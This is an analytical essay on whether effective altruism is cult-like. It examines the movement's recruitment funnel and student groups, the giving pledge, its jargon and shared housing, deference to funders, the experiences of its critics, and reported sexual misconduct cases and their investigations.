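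Robinson's reply works better against the memo than against Torres. If most of the money goes to the health of poor people abroad, the movement is hard to describe as a conspiracy about AI. But a group can spend its money well and still mistreat its members. His willingness to explain the movement's ideas in public would matter more under Brennan's criteria, where secrecy about a group's teachings is a warning sign. However, the head of an organisation under attack would promise openness anyway.

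AFP also spoke to Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the pledge organisation Giving What We Can. He thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if that means its story sometimes goes untold. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian charity and was attending an EA conference in New York, said people belong to the movement because they share values rather than an identity, and that they interpret those values differently. The lack of a single leader is evidence that the movement doesn't have Lifton's first feature, but Brennan's linchpin could be a writer or donor with no title.

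Peter Singer responded more angrily in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column for Project Syndicate. He writes that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He reports that GiveWell has directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and estimates that these donations will save over 340,000 lives. The Life You Can Save, which he founded, has raised more than $140 million. Singer has argued for this kind of giving for half a century, so he is hardly neutral. His figures are a good reply to officials who treat the movement as only a campaign against AI, but they don't show what it asks of its donors.

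The Economist had less to defend, and its leader in the Hindustan Times calls the charge that effective altruists are undemocratic, dangerous and cultish "too crude". The leader praises their charitable roots and their record of predicting rapid progress in AI, and finds that they will enthusiastically debate any topic, however controversial. Only this willingness to debate is evidence about cults in the strict sense, because Lifton's sacred science forbids it. Even that evidence is not conclusive, because people may freely debate controversial topics such as the moral worth of insects and still hesitate to criticise whoever pays their salaries.

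The Economist's editorial also makes its own criticisms, one of which resembles Sankar's. It recalls that Lenin thought intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood the workers' interests better than the workers did. People who believe they act for trillions of future lives may stop listening to their neighbours in the same way. The Economist fears that control of AI will give effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it, though it does not expect them to bring back the guillotine. If that is right, the people in danger are mostly outside the movement, and a definition of cults based on how a group treats its own members would not cover that danger.

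## How effective altruism recruits

Lifton's criteria concern what a group does to its members, which starts with how it recruits them. Effective altruists call recruiting people and keeping them involved "community building". Some do it for pay, and they try to measure the results.

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism drew recruitment as a funnel, a model taken from marketing, according to *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023), a critical study published by the University of Antwerp. People who have only heard of the movement enter at the wide top. Those who stay become followers, then participants, then contributors, and a few reach the core, where they devote their careers to the movement. Organisers call losing people along the way "leakage". In 2019 the movement's website advised them that getting a few people all the way through mattered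 more than moving everyone down one stage.

### From the student fair to a job

In the movement's 2024 survey, 17.9 per cent of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. Only about 8 per cent first heard of it from a local or university group, such as those with tables at freshers' fairs. *EA Survey 2022* had put personal contacts at 22.6 per cent and 80,000 Hours at 13.5 per cent. The share who first heard of it through LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, fell from 39.1 per cent in 2014 to single digits.

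The survey's analysts also read 1,196 accounts of these first encounters. In 31.2 per cent, someone had been actively promoting the movement, for example with an advert or a talk. In another 24 per cent, people had come across something effective altruists had made, and in the remaining 44.8 per cent outreach played no part. All these figures come from people who stayed interested enough to fill in a survey, and 18.5 per cent of them reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without those respondents, the charity's share of first encounters falls from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent.

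The group may give the student a free book, which makes the case at more length than a conversation across a table allows. In 2018 someone told an organiser in London that the free books made the group look like a cult, and compared them to free Bibles. Organisers of the Boston meetups lend their books instead.

The next step is an introductory "fellowship", a discussion course that usually follows a syllabus from the movement's central organisations. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023), a former president of the group at Columbia University in New York, sarcastically outlines its eight-week version. The course starts with how much good one person can do and how much charities differ, then moves on to animals, existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students then discuss their own views, and in the last week they hear what to do next. Leong (2024), who asked how FTX's collapse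 had affected student groups, gathered figures showing that 291 people in the Netherlands completed the course in 2022 and 212 in 2023, a fall of 27 per cent. One country's figures can't show that FTX's collapse caused the fall.

Organisers also invite students to talk one to one, sometimes on a walk, about the movement's ideas and their careers. Gleiberman links the emphasis on such meetings to Kerry Vaughan, who worked on community building at the Centre. Vaughan argued in 2017 that complicated ideas lose their nuance in the mass media and that people change their minds more readily in person. Some groups have recorded details of these conversations, without asking the students, in the kind of database sales teams use to track customers.

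A keen student may then go on a retreat or travel to a conference at the movement's expense. Organisers flew Banerjee to San Francisco three months after he got involved. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference, EA Global, then went straight to a retreat. In the 2024 survey, 24.9 per cent of highly engaged respondents said EA Global had been important in getting them involved, compared with 3.3 per cent of the less engaged. Committed people are more likely to apply, so the gap doesn't show that conferences create commitment.

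The careers charity 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical working life, offers a website, a podcast, a job board and personal advice. In 2024, 59.2 per cent of respondents called it important in getting them involved, up from about 20 per cent ten years earlier. Staff measure success in "plan changes", or users who changed their career plans because of the charity. A user survey by 80,000 Hours shows that staff rate each change on a scale that goes up to ten. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a machine-written reference page whose figures need checking, lists over 10 million readers and over 3,000 significant plan changes, or roughly one for every 3,000 readers. It puts the charity's funding at more than $10 million, 80 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving.

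Recruitment can lead to a grant or a job. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid students to run groups and in 2021 offered university lecturers about $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or longtermism. Ordinary jobs in the movement attract far more applicants than there are places, but its leaders still look for particular skills. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a leaders' meeting said which skills the movement needed most and how much different kinds of recruit were worth. The 2024 EA Survey analysis took the leaders' answers to mean that the movement should ideally grow fast.

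Many organisers have judged their success by how many "highly engaged" members they produce, meaning people who know the ideas well and build their careers around them. These members are easy to count because they take jobs at EA organisations and attend conferences. A civil servant who once read a book by MacAskill and now thinks harder about cost-effectiveness isn't counted.

### Whom the methods put off

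In 2022 a student who had read about effective altruism for years but avoided the local group published a long critique on the movement's forum. The student argued that optimising for highly engaged members drives away the people the movement most needs, and cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Leaders had imagined a larger movement that still reasoned carefully, but by the time student organisers with budgets were carrying out the plan, the aim had become to make more people enthusiastic.

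The essay imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice has met plenty of people with a grand theory and a polished argument. She challenges the assumptions in the first session, and the organisers thank her and carry on as if she had agreed. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. He finds the arguments persuasive and wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong, so an organiser with a recruitment target will spend her time on him.

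Even a slight bias of this kind adds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all newcomers are like Alice and half like Bob, and that at each of four stages Alice is 20 per cent less likely than Bob to continue. She is then 41 per cent (0.8⁴) as likely as Bob to remain after all four, so people like her make up 29 per cent of the remaining group. Fast growth would spread the bias. The essay describes an organiser who produces ten highly engaged members a year, two of whom become equally productive organisers. If all the organisers carried on, their number would triple every year, and in the fifth year alone they would bring in 810 people, all recruited in the same way.

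The evidence in the essay is mostly anecdotal. A friend of the writer took the introductory course at another university, raised objections when the organisers asked for them, and never got a satisfying answer. Some organisers read their pitch from a script. One admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it could turn a new student into an AI safety researcher. An organiser in Cambridge added that, of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed at a freshers' fair, volunteers had overheard about ten groups of three calling the movement a cult.

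Another reader objected that Alice and Bob are invented, and that one could just as easily imagine the sceptic joining and the aimless student going to another table. That is true, and thirty people at a fair are a small sample. But surveys of members can't settle the question either, because they leave out people like Alice, who aren't members. The essay suggests offering pizza to people who quit the course in exchange for feedback, which would be a cheap way to learn more.

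In the discussion of *Community builders spend too much time community building*, one organiser also gives a practical defence of marketing: a new group can't do much until it has at least three seriously committed members, so it may need to market itself more heavily than an established group should. The 2022 essay partly agrees about AI safety, where one person who does the research may be worth more than a hundred engineers who think it sounds important. In government or management, it suggests, many sympathetic people may be worth more than one committed member.

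### An organiser's account

As a recruit, Banerjee heard almost everyone at his first retreat say that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and went home calling himself a longtermist. Members approved without asking for his reasons, but when he later had doubts, he found he had to explain himself.

As president of the Columbia group, he did the same to others. At the end of one course he asked five students which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. He thinks he should have asked those two how they reached their view.

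Banerjee believes that retreats weaken people's defences against bad arguments. Participants are in an unfamiliar place among confident people who know more than they do, and the timetable leaves them no time to look up counterarguments. This resembles Lifton's milieu control, but it lasts only a few days, after which the students return to lectures and to friends who have never heard of longtermism. Banerjee also ran a retreat for students from four universities, and says he persuaded none of them to take the movement seriously. Like Barker's study of the Moonies, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the recruitment technique is irresistible.

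A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the rationalists, said its workshops used an equally intense setting to make people open to changing their minds. This seemed risky to the commenter, who was impressed that they taught only methods of thinking, though many staff were convinced of the need to reduce existential risk. The commenter was dismayed to hear that student groups used the same kind of setting to promote a particular cause.

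Banerjee also objects to his pay for running the group, which he calls outrageous. Other student clubs rely on volunteers, and in his experience most EA organisers come from wealthy families and would have done the work anyway. He proposes paying only those who need it, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. His account covers one group in detail and others only through conversations with organisers at selective American universities. He suspects that he overstates how much course leaders influence students, since those who become committed mostly held similar views beforehand.

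### Recruits who are still at school

*The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, published in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, is a former recruit's account of attending a ten-day summer school called Leaf in 2022. The programme cost over £2,000 per participant, but participants paid nothing. They stayed in an Oxford college, ate in restaurants and went bowling, and between outings they discussed whether factory farming, engineered diseases or hostile AI was the worst problem. They also watched promotional videos about Sam Bankman-Fried, who came across as a saint. The recruit, then seventeen, was at a conference in Berlin barely a month after first hearing of the movement. When somebody asked whether the movement was really a cult, most of the group cheerfully agreed that it was.

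People joked about belonging to a cult in front of a newcomer, so they were presumably not afraid of being overheard. The article describes no threats and no difficulty in leaving, and the author left. The arguments didn't persuade everyone either. The students thought Bankman-Fried's plan to get rich and give the money away was short-sighted. The author worries more that the generosity attracted ambitious teenagers who wanted essay prizes and free trips, but a working-class participant valued a first experience of Oxford-style debate. The author became a vegetarian, met a girlfriend at Leaf and still wants a career that does some good. Leaf's director, Jamie Harris, told Cherwell that its alumni include pupils who raise money for cost-effective charities and research how to improve government decisions.

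Gleiberman describes a more troubling case. Within about a year of getting involved, a 17-year-old had completed work experience at Nick Bostrom's institute, an internship at an EA charity and a summer programme, and had won a full university scholarship and a $50,000 fellowship. The teenager also had a grant to leave school early, move to Oxford and study for A-levels in a building that housed several EA organisations. Nothing suggests that this person was unhappy. But even if everyone is kind, someone who gets money, a place to study and a career from one movement before turning eighteen has a lot to lose by changing their mind.

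Some insiders worry about this too. In *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, Lorenz (2023) focuses on how recruitment could harm students and teenagers rather than the movement, and raises questions without proposing solutions.

### A public face and an inner agenda

Gleiberman's main accusation is that the whole path depends on ambiguity. She followed the movement online for four years without taking part, collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. She concludes that effective altruists have told the public and new recruits that doing good means giving to proven charities for the world's poor, while telling committed members that it means making AI safe and protecting the far future. Both groups used the same words, such as "impartiality", which newcomers took to mean that people matter equally wherever they live and committed members took to mean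 that people matter equally whenever they live. A newcomer who accepted the first meaning was already closer to accepting the second.

Her best evidence is what members wrote to one another. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can told a high-school student that the project that became 80,000 Hours was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face, because sending money to Africa was the only thing "immediately comprehensible as Good". That year Scott Alexander agreed that supporters of AI charities should be fairly quiet about them in public. Some members who had joined because of the malaria nets later complained of a bait and switch.

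These quotations prove that some influential people wanted to recruit in this way, but not that the movement had a settled plan to do so. Gleiberman also quotes Ozy Brennan, who urged members to name whichever cause they really thought best, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was wary of letting malaria nets stand for the whole movement. They had this argument on public websites. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and points out that 80,000 Hours has put AI and existential risk at the top of its list of problems since 2016. One member she quotes joined because of GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism and never felt tricked.

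Gleiberman decided not to interview members because the Centre coaches them on how to talk to outsiders. That was sensible, but it meant that no member could tell her whether an old post still reflected their views. She also treats people who put global poverty first as marginal to the real movement, but respondents to the 2024 survey would have given present-day human causes slightly more of the movement's resources than longtermist ones. She would answer that founders and funders decide where the movement goes, and the evidence mostly supports her on that point.

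A gap between what a movement says and what it ultimately aims at isn't necessarily dishonest. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) asks whether effective altruism is esoteric, meaning roughly that following it well involves not always presenting it openly. He suggests that it partly is, because people who want to do the most good often have to use that aim to choose more immediate goals, then work towards those. He considers the question empirical and doesn't claim to have settled it. A doctor who wants to improve the world may think only about her patients all day without deceiving them. The 2011 advice was different because it involved letting people believe that their interest in poverty was the point.

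Introductory materials have since become more candid. By 2019 a guide for organisers warned that mentioning only poverty could mislead people and later feel to them like a bait and switch. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introductory page, now discusses the shortage of AI safety researchers alongside malaria nets. The course at Columbia still moved from charity to AI over several weeks, but any course has to begin with some topic, and students who can read the whole syllabus in advance can see that it leads to AI.

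### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. The version of the announcement on its website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), says "within the next decade". Older articles on other causes would stay online. In April the charity left Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation it had shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to its own review, it has also restarted its headhunting for employers, which it calls "sourcing".

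The announcement makes it clear that 80,000 Hours is not mainly about poverty, so the charge of concealment no longer fits the movement's most important recruiter. But the change supports Gleiberman's view of who decides. One young member complained on the forum about the lack of consultation, noting that roughly 80 per cent of new material would be about AGI. Another asked whether the charity had considered a separate brand for AI careers, and what would happen to people who usually come to the movement through global health or animal welfare. Of those who joined most recently before the 2024 survey, 24.6 per cent had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, so its focus on AGI may well narrow the range of people who join.

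Arden Koehler, replying to a critic of the change, admitted that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a plan with enough focus to succeed. She saw some worrying signs of this in AI safety, but had also met people there who questioned the prevailing views.

### Reforms

After FTX collapsed, Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy spent part of 2023 reviewing possible reforms. About a dozen other people from the movement advised them (Wise 2023, *Project on organizational reforms in EA*). According to *2023 project on reforms in EA*, the three could only make recommendations. Two of them worked for organisations that might have needed reforming.

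Changes to student groups were more concrete. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university team replied to Banerjee in a personal capacity, apologised for his experience at one of its events and described the team's work. The team already interviewed would-be organisers and put counterarguments to them. It most often declined to support a group because the organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding the arguments. Students now had to ask for a stipend instead of getting one by default, and received the full amount only at the end of the semester. The team was considering ending stipends altogether. A new programme gave people starting groups a mentor. The Centre later piloted a university programme, and it still invites students to apply for help with starting a group.

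In 2023 the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff looked after about 100 groups, so the Centre could hardly have known what happened in most of them. The 2022 essay said that some organisers had known about effective altruism for only a few months, and mentors should help with that. None of these measures is a way to find out why people leave after the first session.

### Student groups for AI safety

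Banerjee's essay also prompted a suggestion that AI safety should have its own movement. One influential member replied that AI was in danger of "eating EA", and that student groups find it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Another commenter proposed separate conferences and student groups for AI safety, which would share most of their members with EA at first and gradually separate from it. A third objected that people who come to AI safety through EA's principles shouldn't have to leave EA.

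Separate AI safety groups already existed. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group, to rent and furnish an office for a year. Students elsewhere take courses on AI alignment like the one that unsettled Clark, and can then apply for research training. Longterm Wiki reports that MATS, one of the largest such programmes, takes over 100 people a year and that 78 per cent of its alumni work on alignment. It also says that Anthropic pays participants in its own programme $2,100 a week and hires over 40 per cent of them full time. If those figures are right, someone can now go from a reading group to a paid job in AI safety without discussing malaria nets or giving away a tenth of their income.

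This avoids the bait and switch, because the subject is in the group's name. It also asks less of members. The organiser in Cambridge had come to prefer groups built around a single problem because people can join one without making it part of their identity. But these groups are only partly independent of effective altruism. Gleiberman counts the Harvard team as an EA group, and the movement's largest funder paid for its office. They also have the problem of Alice and Bob. A student who doubts that AI is dangerous has little reason to join an AI safety group, whereas a course on effective altruism at least has a week in which students can argue that malaria matters more.

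## Community norms that strike outsiders as cult-like

Someone who stays in the movement after the introductory course may give away a tenth of her salary, share a house with other members and use jargon her parents can't follow. Many effective altruists do none of this, but outsiders notice the ones who do.

### Giving away a tenth of one's income

TIME reported in February 2023 that thousands of people had pledged at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they consider highly effective. The pledge is for life, and some people pledge much more. The New Atlantis describes a Boston couple who pledged half their income every year and claim to have spent only $15,000 of the $245,000 they earned in one year.

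Members mostly justify the pledge by what the money can do. GiveWell estimates that saving a child's life costs about $5,500, so someone who earns $55,000 and gives a tenth of it to the right charity can expect to save about one life a year. A promise also makes it harder to stop giving when the rent goes up.

The pledge to donate part of one's income reminds outsiders of tithing, and of gurus who live off their followers' savings. Tithing is a fair comparison and a closer one than gurus, since donors choose the charity and much of the money buys things like malaria nets, though some goes to organisations inside the movement. No court or committee enforces the pledge. However, a student who signs at nineteen promises part of an income she has never had, and may find the promise hard to keep once she has children.

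Members of the movement complain more about guilt than about poverty. One member argues in a critique on the EA Forum that tying morality to measurable impact gives people a crippling sense of responsibility and burns them out. The pledge may ease this guilt, because it sets an amount that an anxious person can treat as enough.

### Why costly demands can strengthen a group

A demand like this can make a group stronger even if nobody is forced to meet it. The American economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how in the 1990s, most famously in his article "Why Strict Churches Are Strong". He wanted to know why churches with odd rules about clothes and food often do better than easygoing ones. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats a religion as a club whose members produce the benefits for one another. Hymns sound better when everybody sings, and a congregation can look after its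 sick only if enough people help. Free riders, who enjoy these benefits without contributing, make the club worse for everyone else.

A church can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can demand something costly and visible that only enthusiasts will put up with. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a group has twenty members. Ten contribute 10 units of effort each, ten contribute 2, and everyone receives the average:

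(10 × 10 + 10 × 2) ÷ 20 = 6

Each member gets 6 when everyone stays, and anyone who leaves can get only 4 elsewhere, so the half-hearted stay. The group then requires a ridiculous haircut that leaves each member 3 worse off. If everyone stayed, each would now get 6 − 3 = 3, so the half-hearted leave for the 4 they can get elsewhere. The ten who remain receive an average of 10, or 10 − 3 = 7 after the haircut. They are better off than before, even though the haircut itself is a pure waste.

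The example is a little too neat. The committed members also have only 3 until the others leave, so they must either expect the others to leave or have less to gain outside. And if the half-hearted members left one at a time, the last six would have no reason to follow. With ten committed and six half-hearted members, the average is 112 ÷ 16 = 7, which leaves 4 after the haircut, the same as they could get elsewhere.

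A rule therefore works better if it burdens half-hearted members more than enthusiasts. A ban on drinking and on friendships with outsiders hardly affects someone who spends every evening at church, but it is a real loss to someone with a busy life elsewhere. If the rule reduces each half-hearted member's benefit by 6, then even a single one who stayed with the ten enthusiasts would get only about 9.3 − 6 = 3.3, and would leave.

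Real churches are a poor test of the theory because they differ in so many other ways. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, who admit that other explanations are hard to ignore in such groups, tested it in a laboratory with volunteers who shared no faith. The volunteers could join groups in which the money they kept for themselves earned less. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who joined them contributed more and ended up better off.

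Nobody in Iannaccone's model is trapped. The haircut drives people out, whereas a cult in the strict sense tries to keep them in. The difference depends on whether leaving ends a burden or creates one. If leaving would also mean losing a home and a job together worth 3 to a member, the value of her outside option falls from 4 to 1, and she may put up with treatment that would otherwise make her leave. The pledge is a burden that ends when she leaves, because a member who gives up on the movement can keep her money. Shared houses and jobs can create burdens that begin when she leaves.

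The model fits effective altruism only partly, since the pledge is optional and the money isn't wasted. Having to explain to relatives why shrimp matter may be closer to the haircut. The model also includes only members' effort. In a real group, members who contribute little because they doubt the plan leave along with the idlers, and the group no longer hears their doubts.

### Private vocabulary

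Effective altruists speak of "x-risk" (existential risk), "updating" (changing one's mind in response to evidence) and being "cause-neutral" (not committed in advance to one problem). They express likelihood in percentages. Members find this quicker and more exact than ordinary speech, and a forecast of 20 per cent is easier to check than "it might happen". Surgeons and sailors use jargon for similar reasons. But a newcomer who can't follow the conversation may feel that she is among members of a sect, and Lifton's criteria for thought reform include stock phrases that replace argument.

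In at least one case, the community's jargon did replace argument. In November 2022, after an incident of sexual harassment, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at EA conferences, wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. TIME reports that one commenter said her post would "pollute the epistemic environment" and was "net-negative for solving the problem". In plain English, the commenter was saying that she had made the discussion worse and wouldn't help anyone, and a reader of that version would ask why. Gopalakrishnan took the post down.

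Numbers can get in the way too. When two women accused a man who helped run a shared house in San Francisco of sexual misconduct, which he denied, the residents discussed it in an online document. One estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that there was a chance of between 27 and 96 per cent that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". These figures fit a house of about 31 people picked at random:

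1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27 per cent, and 1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 96 per cent

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the accusations, and the residents had to decide what to do about one man whom two particular women had accused.

### Shared houses, work and romance

Roughly a third of that house's residents were effective altruists. The rest included AI researchers, rationalists and company founders. The house had no formal link to the movement, though it often hosted EA events. People shared it partly because rents in the Bay Area are very high. Members also like living with people who care about the same problems, and conversations over dinner can lead to good ideas.

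To outsiders, the shared housing looks like a commune, especially when housemates are also colleagues and lovers. Many effective altruists are polyamorous, meaning they have several romantic relationships at once with everyone's consent. There are no current data on how many, but a former EA data scientist guessed about 30 per cent. TIME acknowledges that plenty of people, including many women, take part enthusiastically. Gopalakrishnan, however, said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join a polyamorous group, and that when she refused they shamed or pressured her, presenting monogamy as less rational.

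The overlap can do harm even when everyone is polite. After TIME's article, a woman who had spent seven years in a mostly male part of the movement described her experience on the forum. For a while it seemed that every senior researcher she approached for mentoring wanted to date her, then avoided her when she said no, which damaged her career. In the Bay Area, a couple of men controlled access to the offices, events and extra funding she needed, and at least one of them had asked her out. Most of these men were respectful, so she had no particular incident to report. She also expected to lose her access if she made a fuss. Someone in her position can lose out by complaining as well as by leaving.

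Other women have had better experiences. *Things that can make EA a good place for women* compares the movement favourably, mainly with academia, though its author concedes that EA may not seem special to someone from a feminist workplace.

Most members don't live apart from the world either. *Effective Altruism's Lifestyle Dilemma* describes an EA conference in Washington where its writer hoped to meet rebels against established institutions. He was disappointed to find that more than two-thirds of the people he spoke to were loyal to those institutions, and that their friends, newspapers and often their jobs belonged to the same establishment. He acknowledges that Washington is bound to attract such people, so his sample mainly shows how different the movement can look from one city to the next.

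### Deference to a few thinkers and funders

Members often adopt the opinions of a few well-known people on subjects they haven't studied, and much of the movement depends on a few donors, so outsiders suspect that the members are following gurus. Both have ordinary explanations. Nobody has time to check the evidence on malaria, shrimp welfare and neural networks, so it makes sense to trust people who have been right before, and new charities take money from whoever offers it.

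Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, partly supports a milder version of the suspicion. Before joining the Centre, he took over the American arm of its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, to lead it through the collapse of FTX. He found that it and many other EA organisations went too far in hiring people for shared values over expertise. He also concluded that the movement had trusted Sam Bankman-Fried's circle "too easily and too fast", and lost tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work as a result.

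The question of trust came up again in 2026, when Manifund, a platform that funds projects, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister company Alameda Research and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. Robinson objected in public. He wrote that "nobody runs EA" and that Manifund could hire whom it liked, but also that the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events. Both statements are true but slightly in tension, since no leader could forbid the appointment, yet one organisation could shut another out of the conferences where members look for jobs.

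### Critics inside the movement

Effective altruists ask for criticism more eagerly than most movements do. In 2022 they held a contest with cash prizes for the best criticisms of their own work. This doesn't look like cult behavior, and members often point to it.

Some critics nevertheless say they were afraid. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had joined the movement as an enthusiast, and Luke Kemp argued in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Colleagues had warned that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them and their institutions funding. In January 2023 a group of members anonymously published a long critique, "Doing EA Better". They thought many others agreed but kept quiet for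 fear of losing jobs, grants and access to EA spaces.

These reports are good evidence of fear but much weaker evidence of retaliation. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears were justified. This would be hard to find out, because a funder who rejects a critic's application may honestly think it weak, and the critic has no way of telling. Comparing critics' success in winning grants with that of similar applicants who had kept quiet might show little, because there are so few prominent critics.

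The fear matters even if it is mistaken, because people who believe that criticism is dangerous will keep it to themselves. A contest can't do much about this, because it rewards the critic once, while the funder she has annoyed will be there for the rest of her career. Some criticisms are also harder to welcome than others. An organisation loses little by paying someone to find a mistake in a malaria calculation, but it may lose a lot by inviting people to ask whether its main donor has too much power.

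Still, both critiques appeared, and effective altruists read and argued about them on their own forum.

### When AI outweighs everything else

Some members who put AI first seem to think almost nothing else matters. They reason that the whole future is at stake, so an hour spent protecting it is worth more than an hour spent on anything else.

*The tyranny of existential risk* (2024), an essay on the EA Forum, applies that reasoning to private life. Philosophers have long objected to moral theories that demand too much of people, usually in the context of giving more to charity. The essay argues that existential risk makes a severe demand nearly crippling, because when so much is at stake, it is difficult to justify spending any time or money on other projects. It describes the result as "the total subjugation of all other values".

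The conclusion follows only for someone who counts all those future people and also thinks she must always do whatever is best. Someone who wants to stop AI from killing her family can work hard at it and still go to her daughter's school play.

In another forum post, someone who has spent several years around people in AI safety describes how the belief can make disagreement difficult. The author writes that members who expect superintelligence soon tend to assume that doubters haven't engaged with the arguments, reason badly, are evil, or are too frightened to face the truth. That leaves no room for someone who has studied the arguments and found them unconvincing. The author admits that the post rests on impressions. One reader replied that AI safety researchers outside EA are much more cautious, and also worry about war and inequality. Another compared the outlook to "totalizing" religious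 beliefs, which make the whole world about a coming apocalypse or utopia, but added that this label doesn't refute the belief.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the rationalist community. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post that quotes the news agency's reporting, describes a woman who asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders. Her peers dismissed these as minor character flaws that mattered little compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. A commenter on LessWrong has also heard people excuse poor working conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency. These are a few people's recollections and can't show how common the attitude is. But even if AI risk is an emergency, that is a bad reason to excuse mistreatment, because a field that drives away capable women and exhausts its staff will do less to reduce the risk.

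*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now simply call themselves people working on AI safety. They thank EA for pointing them to the right problem but see no further use for its ideas. They may also avoid some of the movement's odder customs.

### Sexual misconduct: allegations and findings

For a 2023 investigation, TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who had lived among them. Seven women said they had experienced misconduct, from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, and several called the movement's dynamics cult-like. One said a much older effective altruist had recruited her into his polyamorous relationship while she was still at college. Another said a man who steered promising students towards jobs had her flown to Britain for an interview and put her up in his home, where he made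 a sexual remark to her.

TIME checked these allegations with other people involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. It did not name most of the accused, because the women feared retaliation, so readers seldom heard the other side. The man from the San Francisco house did respond. He said that his former girlfriend had accused him only after a messy breakup and that his co-leader was using the allegations to control the house. The two women said that a mediator brought in by a resident had cast doubt on them and advised against going to the police. The mediator said that she believed the women but that they had misrepresented her words, and she admitted that she had not handled the disputes perfectly.

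Julia Wise, who dealt with such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and some far more serious. The Centre later said that it had already acted on several of the cases in the article, including by banning the accused from its events, and had not known about others. This doesn't show whether the movement is worse than a university or a technology company, because the movement has no list of members and many victims never complain. A journalist who considers herself part of the movement asked in Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) whether it could police itself at all. No one has the authority over a house party that an employer has over a workplace.

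Owen Cotton-Barratt, the man in the story about the job interview, resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK. Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley, writing with the rest of that board, said his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he accepted he had made significant mistakes and regretted his behaviour in other cases too. His case led the British and American boards to hire the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate both him and the Centre's Community Health team, which included Wise.

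In 2024, the boards of Effective Ventures published their findings that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that he continued after Wise told him his behaviour was inappropriate. They also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He said this last finding confused him. The boards banned him from their organisations' activities for two years, until February 2025, and required him to take training before returning. He apologised and said the findings gave a broadly accurate overall impression.

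They also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and no policy required her to pass the case to a colleague. She told the full boards about him only after TIME's article appeared. The boards saw no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, and ordered the team to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when to involve senior people. Only the boards and their lawyers have seen the investigators' full report, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

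In February 2026 a second case showed how much remained to be done. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) describes what happened to her as an employee of the Centre. In November 2024 a colleague sent managers a document that included a sexualised account of her rape, which had nothing to do with her work, and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. Nobody acted to protect her for nine months, until she complained. An outside lawyer then concluded that it was harassment, but the Centre still expected her to work in the same office as the man, and she resigned. On appeal, a second investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

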